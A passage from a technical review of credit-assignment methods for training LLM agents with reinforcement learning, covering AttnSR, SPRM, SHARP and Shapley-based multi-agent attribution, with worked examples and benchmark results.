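The method scores each step's relevance using the model's attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each earlier part of the text as it writes. It works backwards from the last step, and relevance shrinks by 15% at each link. For example, if the last step gives a weight of 0.3 to step 2 and 0.1 to step 1, and step 2 gives a weight of 0.4 to step 1, then step 2 has a relevance of 0.85 × 0.3, or about 0.26. Step 1 has a relevance of 0.85 × (0.1 + 0.26 × 0.4), or about 0.17, just over half of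 which comes through step 2. Attention to the reply that followed a step also counts towards that step's relevance, so a clarifying question can get credit when the agent later uses the customer's answer.

After a correction that favors earlier steps slightly, the method converts these numbers into shares $p_k$ that sum to 1. The added reward for step k is

$$s_k = 0.25\,C\,(R - \bar{R})\,p_k$$

where $\bar{R}$ is a running average of past scores and C is a confidence between 0 and 1. The confidence is high when the last step attends strongly to a few earlier steps and different layers of the model agree about which ones. The complete run therefore earns

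$$R + 0.25\,C\,(R - \bar{R})$$

Extra steps can't push the added rewards beyond 0.25 in total, so padding gains little. But the added rewards can change which policy is best, as *AttnSR* acknowledges. With a running average of 0.5, a success earns between 1 and 1.125, and a failure between -0.125 and 0, depending on C. A policy that succeeds 60% of the time, with full confidence in its successes and none in its failures, earns 0.675 on average. One that succeeds 70% of the time, with no confidence in its successes and full confidence in its failures, earns 0.6625, so the policy that succeeds less often earns more. This example is contrived and extreme, and real policies probably differ much less in confidence.

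If C were the same for every run, the problem would disappear. With the running average held fixed, the total would be a positive multiple of R minus a constant, so it would rank policies the same way R does.

#### A control with a safer total

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with PPO in three text-based environments. In ALFWorld the agent does household chores, in WebShop it buys products, and in ScienceWorld it carries out school science procedures. On ALFWorld, the success rate rose from 91.2% with ordinary PPO to 97.1% with AttnSR. AttnSR solved 20 tasks that PPO failed and failed 4 that PPO solved. Results improved from 28.6% to 30.9% on ScienceWorld and from 40.2% to 41.0% on WebShop, but neither gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

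A control ignored attention and gave later steps proportionally more of the added reward. It also set the confidence to 1 in every run, so its total was $1.25R - 0.25\bar{R}$, which kept the ranking of policies except in runs with a single step. This control reached 92.3%, well below AttnSR, whose total isn't guaranteed to keep that ranking. This is evidence that the guarantee doesn't explain the difference in performance, though the control also changed which steps got the reward.

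Which method scores higher depends on when training stops. After one pass through the training tasks, the control led PPO by 43.4% to 36.5%. After the third pass it trailed by 79.2% to 89.4%, and after the fourth it led by one percentage point. Each method was trained only once, so that final difference is weak evidence that the control is better.

Other ways of scoring steps did about as well as AttnSR. An adaptation of TARL, in which a language model judges each turn, solved 265 of the 274 ALFWorld tasks, and AttnSR solved 266.

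#### What success rates conceal

Agents with similar success rates can behave quite differently, and a higher rate doesn't show what improved. On ALFWorld, AttnSR's agents averaged fewer steps than PPO's (15.5 versus 19.3) because they failed less often. Failures on this benchmark last more than 100 steps, and AttnSR had 8 of them while PPO had 24. On the 246 tasks that both agents solved, AttnSR's took slightly more steps than PPO's (12.0 versus 11.2).

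On ScienceWorld, the agent found shorter solutions, averaging 7.4 steps instead of 11.1 on tasks that both agents solved. It also ended more runs itself (18.4% instead of 12.2%), so some of the overall reduction in steps may come from giving up sooner. On WebShop, its runs grew from 5.9 steps to 8.0 with no clear benefit.

With a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model, success on ALFWorld rose from 79.6% to 87.2%, while the share of runs that broke the required format for tool calls rose from zero to 2.6%. When the same model was trained with GRPO, more than a third of its runs ended in format errors, with or without AttnSR. A method that helped this model write valid tool calls could raise its success rate a lot without assigning credit any better.

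### Modelling how steps interact

The methods above score each step without measuring which steps depend on each other. Bao, Ip and colleagues (2026) measure some of these dependencies directly in *SPRM*, but they worked on mathematics and code and didn't train tool-using agents.

They begin with the Aumann-Shapley value, a version of the Shapley value for quantities that can vary smoothly. Instead of adding whole turns in different orders, it fades all of them in together and credits each with its effect along the way. Imagine that the support agent's question and answer each have a dial from 0 to 1, and write the customer's chances as 0.2 + 0.3a + 0.4qa, where q is the setting for the question and a the setting for the answer. If both dials turn up together from 0 to 1, the credits are

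$$c_q = \int_0^1 0.4\,\alpha\,d\alpha = 0.2, \qquad c_a = \int_0^1 (0.3 + 0.4\,\alpha)\,d\alpha = 0.5$$

These equal the Shapley values, and they add up to the required 0.7.

Bao and colleagues first train a small network to predict whether a solution ends correctly, using numerical representations of the question and of every step. They then gradually scale these representations up from zero. The intermediate inputs don't correspond to any text anyone could write, much like the impossible census records in feature attribution. They answer that the path from zero only determines how to allocate the credit and isn't meant as a causal experiment.

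A simpler method is to credit each step with the change in predicted success. But each credit is the difference between two predictions, so when the true change is small, an error in either prediction can reverse the credit's sign. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, a reward model trained on these differences scored 35.5, compared with 50.2 for one trained on the faded-in credits.

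#### Why negative pairs are left out

The faded-in credits can still be wrong, so Bao and colleagues check their signs. They calculate the interaction between a step t and an earlier step u in the same way as for the support agent's question and answer, but with all the other steps present.

Their check takes step t's leave-one-out credit and adds half of the step's average positive interaction with the three steps before it. If the sum has the same sign as the faded-in credit, they keep the step as a training example. Otherwise they discard its label.

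They ignore negative interactions because counting them can penalize a sound step for an error in another step. Suppose an early mistake makes a solution certain to fail, and a later step is correct. Without the mistake, the later step would raise the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.8. With the mistake, it makes no difference, so its leave-one-out credit is 0. The interaction between the two steps is 0 - 0 - 0.8 + 0.2 = -0.6. Counting it would give the later step a negative score, and could do the same to every other sound step after the mistake.

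Ignoring negative pairs also makes the check more lenient towards repetition. Suppose two explanations each raise the chance of success from 0 to 0.8 alone, and together they raise it to 0.9. The second adds only 0.1 to the first, and their interaction is -0.7. If the check counted half of that interaction, the second explanation would score -0.25. This contradicts its positive faded-in credit, so the check would remove its label. Without the negative pair, it scores 0.1 and keeps its positive label. This leniency seems reasonable in mathematics, where an early mistake often ruins everything after it, but it might not be in a support chat full of redundant messages.

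Adding the whole check raised the ProcessBench score from 50.2 to 55.4. Bao and colleagues didn't report a version that checked leave-one-out credit alone, so this gain doesn't show whether the pairwise term helped. A check by another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, also reached 55.4. Adding a further signal, based on how often similar steps appear in successful solutions, brought the score to 60.0.

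Before training the reward model, Bao and colleagues reduced every credit to its sign. A step that contributed 0.01 and one that contributed 0.5 both became a 1, so the training labels no longer added up to the original total. The reward model still helped when they used it to train a small model on mathematics problems, with three repetitions of each method. Accuracy rose from 55.0% before training to 65.2% with a reward for correct answers alone, and to 70.0% with step scores added. With a reward model that had learned to give every step its solution's final label, accuracy reached only 58.2%.

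### Teams of agents

Dividing credit among agents raises the same problem as dividing it among turns. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, a method for teams in which a planner splits up a question and workers research the parts. Although the S stands for "Shapley-based", each worker gets leave-one-out credit, which is the run's score minus its score with that worker masked. The planner gets a multiple of the workers' average positive credit. As with turns, the credits of two indispensable workers sum to 2, while two workers who independently find the same fact both get 0. A planner that relied on only these last two also gets 0.

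SHARP adds these credits to a reward that the whole team shares and to a score for valid tool calls. With Qwen3-8B, it averaged 32.6% on four research benchmarks, compared with 30.8% for MATPO, a similar method without individual credit. On the MuSiQue benchmark, accuracy rose from 47.0% without individual credit to 47.6% with credit for the planner only, 48.0% with credit for the workers only, and 50.8% with both, so credits with no fixed total can evidently help.

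Even after training, only 13.0% of the workers had positive credit and 4.4% had negative credit. *Who Deserves the Reward?* suggests that much of the remaining work may be redundant or neutral. But some of the workers with zero credit may have found an essential fact that another agent also found. Masking a worker's messages also leaves the other agents' messages in place, so if one of them has already quoted the worker's finding, the team still succeeds.

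Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid this collapse without rerunning anything. A language model reads the record of one run, traces each scored fact in the final output back to the agents who supplied it, and so produces a list of the groups that would have been sufficient. The researchers then calculate Shapley values from that list. If either A or B alone would have been enough, each gets 1/2. If the list contains both "B and E" and "B, C and E", the second group is superfluous, so B and E get 1/2 each and C gets nothing.

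In a medical question-answering test with three agents, this method took 85.7% fewer model calls than calculating the Shapley values exhaustively, and the two methods' rankings of the agents had a correlation of 0.81. One would expect that saving if a single run replaced a run for each of the seven possible teams. In this method, a sufficient group always stays sufficient when another agent is added, so the lists can't represent two agents who undo each other's work. Jiang and colleagues exclude such cases from their proof that the method matches the ordinary Shapley value. They use the credits to explain what a team did, and haven't trained agents on them.

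### Has anyone varied only the total?

An experiment testing the requirement itself would have to change only what the credits sum to, without changing how the turns compare with one another. The table lists the comparisons that come closest to this. Scores are percentages of tasks solved, except for SPRM's, which are ProcessBench scores.

| Comparison | Total changed? | Relative shares changed? | Scores |
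|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE: raw gain, then gain relative to the gap | Yes | Yes | 32.4, 34.6 |
| TRACE: gain relative to the gap, then log ratio | Yes | Yes | 34.6, 35.5 |
| AttnSR with PPO: control, then attention | Yes | Yes | 92.3, 97.1 |
| AttnSR with GRPO: equal credit, then attention | No | Yes | 12.4, 20.1 |
| SPRM: without the question, then with it | Yes | Yes | 36.1, 50.2 |

TRACE compares raw gains in log-probability and log ratios, which both telescope and so add up across turns, with raw gains divided by the remaining gap, which do not. Training on the divided gains scored 2.2 points higher than training on raw gains and 0.9 points lower than training on log ratios. With 830 test questions, a score near 35% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and each version had only one training run. All three versions presumably also used the average over three calls, in which case none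 of the credits used in training added up.

The GRPO version of AttnSR moves credit between the steps of a run but keeps the run's average advantage per token, so it changes only how the total is divided. A test of whether credits should add up would need to do the opposite, changing the total while keeping the division fixed. With AttnSR, the number of solved tasks rose from 34 to 55 out of 274. A better division can apparently help a lot when the total is fixed, although frequent format errors make this result hard to interpret.

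SPRM compares two ways of dividing the total credit. The better version gives the question a share, positive or negative, alongside the steps. A hard problem lowers the predicted chance of success before the first step, and the question's share includes that drop. The other version divides the whole total among the steps, and Bao and colleagues think the first step then gets blamed for the problem's difficulty. Making the steps' credits add up to the full total did harm here because the baseline was poor, which a developer could fix by subtracting the predicted score for the question alone.

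AttnSR could be used for a controlled test with little extra work. One group of agents would train with the usual confidence C, which varies from run to run. Another would train with C fixed at its average, so that the total credit is always a constant multiple of the outcome minus a baseline. Both groups would have the same attention shares, model, number of runs and average confidence. Repeating the training several times for each group would show whether agents learn better when the total is guaranteed to rank policies correctly.
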